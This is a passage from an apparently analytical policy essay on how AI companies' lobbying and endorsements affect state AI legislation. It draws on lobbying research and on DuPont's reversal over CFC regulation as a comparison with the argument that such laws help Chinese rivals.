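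Smith studies business as a whole, so by "united" he means far more than agreement among a few AI developers. His explanation also depends on public attention. If voters are paying attention to an issue, a split in the industry may change little, because even a united industry would have lost to public opinion. That fits Illinois, where polls showed large majorities of Democrats and independents on the sponsors' side. His point about shaping beliefs suggests that the race objection may have more effect in advertising and think-tank commentary than in letters to a committee.

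Lobbying campaigns in general fail more often than they succeed. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 issues that groups were lobbying on in Washington and found that 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy. They chose the issues at random, which avoided the usual bias towards famous fights. Baumgartner (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, counted 214 opposing sides across these issues. According to Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*, the researchers covered 1999 to 2002, read 20,000 lobbying reports and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional staff.

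Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. According to a Cato Institute review, business groups had more money and lobbyists, but this had little relation to outcomes for individual groups or coalitions. The status quo was the strongest force, since most attempts to change anything failed.

The side seeking change lost both early battles over state AI laws, as this research would predict. Supporters of SB 1047 failed in 2024, and the companies failed to win a moratorium on state laws in 2025. The laws of California, New York and Illinois went against the pattern. But Baumgartner and his co-authors studied Congress, where a minority can block most bills, whereas Democrats controlled all three state legislatures.

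These studies show that a bill's outcome is a poor measure of whether officials believe the race objection. A governor may veto a bill while thinking the warning about China is nonsense, or sign one while taking it seriously.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, the largest American maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), faced a comparable choice and had a better claim than any AI company to have suffered a unilateral handicap. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation.

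DuPont promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and asked officials to wait two or three years for the science. A spokesman said that CFC-related industry contributed more than $8 billion a year to the economy and employed more than 200,000 Americans. Those figures measured the size of the industry, not the cost of a restriction. The letters that count California's AI startups have the same weakness.

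Some states did not wait. Oregon banned CFCs in aerosols, New York required warning labels, and legislators in a dozen states proposed bills. Companies that bought CFCs moved even faster. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would drop CFC propellants, other consumer brands followed, and federal agencies then proposed ending nonessential aerosol uses. European governments rejected this approach, so producers such as Britain's ICI kept selling CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the American action.

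In 1986 DuPont changed sides and supported international limits on CFCs, after its scientists concluded that growing production would significantly deplete the ozone layer. It waited until the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association it had helped set up, had announced the same change. European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. DuPont broke more sharply with the industry in March 1988, when it announced alone that it would stop making CFCs. This alarmed large customers who had been its political allies for more than a decade.

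People still dispute why it did so. DuPont later told Congress that it had acted voluntarily and on the scientific evidence. In a position statement, it gave a consistent explanation for its earlier resistance, saying that the theory predicted only slow damage, so there had been time to do the research first. One of its managers testified that "not one time that week" had anybody discussed the financial effect of the 1988 decision.

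Maxwell and Briscoe think the finances had been settled earlier. CFCs had earned little since the aerosol ban, while DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and face less competition. Customers would not pay those prices while cheap CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them. It also feared stricter rules from Washington if there was no treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe also credit the alarm over the Antarctic ozone hole and DuPont's habit of working with regulators.

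Greenpeace was harsher, accusing the company in *Du Pont* of having planned all along to control the market in replacements. Falkner (2005) considers more broadly whether corporations gained "hegemonic" influence over ozone policy, and a teaching case from the business school INSEAD (2026) still examines why DuPont did not act in the early 1970s.

Officials could learn from DuPont without settling this. The case for a phase-out became much stronger once the industry conceded that substitutes could be ready within five years. The concession was true, if anything too cautious. Use of the main CFCs fell faster than DuPont had expected, and electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or to methods that needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont's substitute.

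Congress also refused DuPont's other requests. In 1990 it taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes that DuPont wanted to sell. Congress used the company's evidence about feasibility but took back part of its profit, which is a sensible way to treat a supporter suspected of regulatory capture.

The comparison with AI does not hold for foreign competition. DuPont supported the 1987 ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, partly because it had assurances that the treaty would give European producers no competitive advantage. A state AI law offers no such assurance about Chinese developers. DuPont's reversal is therefore not evidence that companies willingly accept a burden their foreign rivals escape. Its losses in the 1970s show that the fear behind the race objection can be realistic.

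### Support as political cover

An official can use a company's support to persuade others even if she learns nothing from it. Letterie and Swank extended their game to an official who needs the approval of a parliament that is more sceptical than she is. She now wants advice both to find out whether the project is good and to persuade the sceptics. The need to persuade gives her a reason to choose an adviser whose leanings are closer to theirs, even if that adviser is a worse guide for her. A senator who has already decided to support an AI bill would therefore rather bring a sceptical governor the support of a developer than that of a safety group, and would prefer a developer with a record of opposing regulation.

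In that game the sceptics change their minds, but cover can work even when nobody's beliefs change. A legislator who has always thought the China argument weak, or has never thought about it, may see less political risk in voting for a bill if she can answer attacks by pointing to OpenAI's support. A legislator who still believes the law will help China can use that support in the same way.

It is hard to tell from a single vote whether a company's support informed a legislator or gave them political cover, but later votes should help show which. A legislator who learned that disclosure rules cost little to comply with will still believe it when the next disclosure bill has no company behind it, while one who wanted cover will need a new endorsement. Cover also has to be public to work, so officials who rely on it have a reason to name its source. If Newsom wanted cover for signing SB 53,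 he seems to have taken it from his experts, not from Anthropic.
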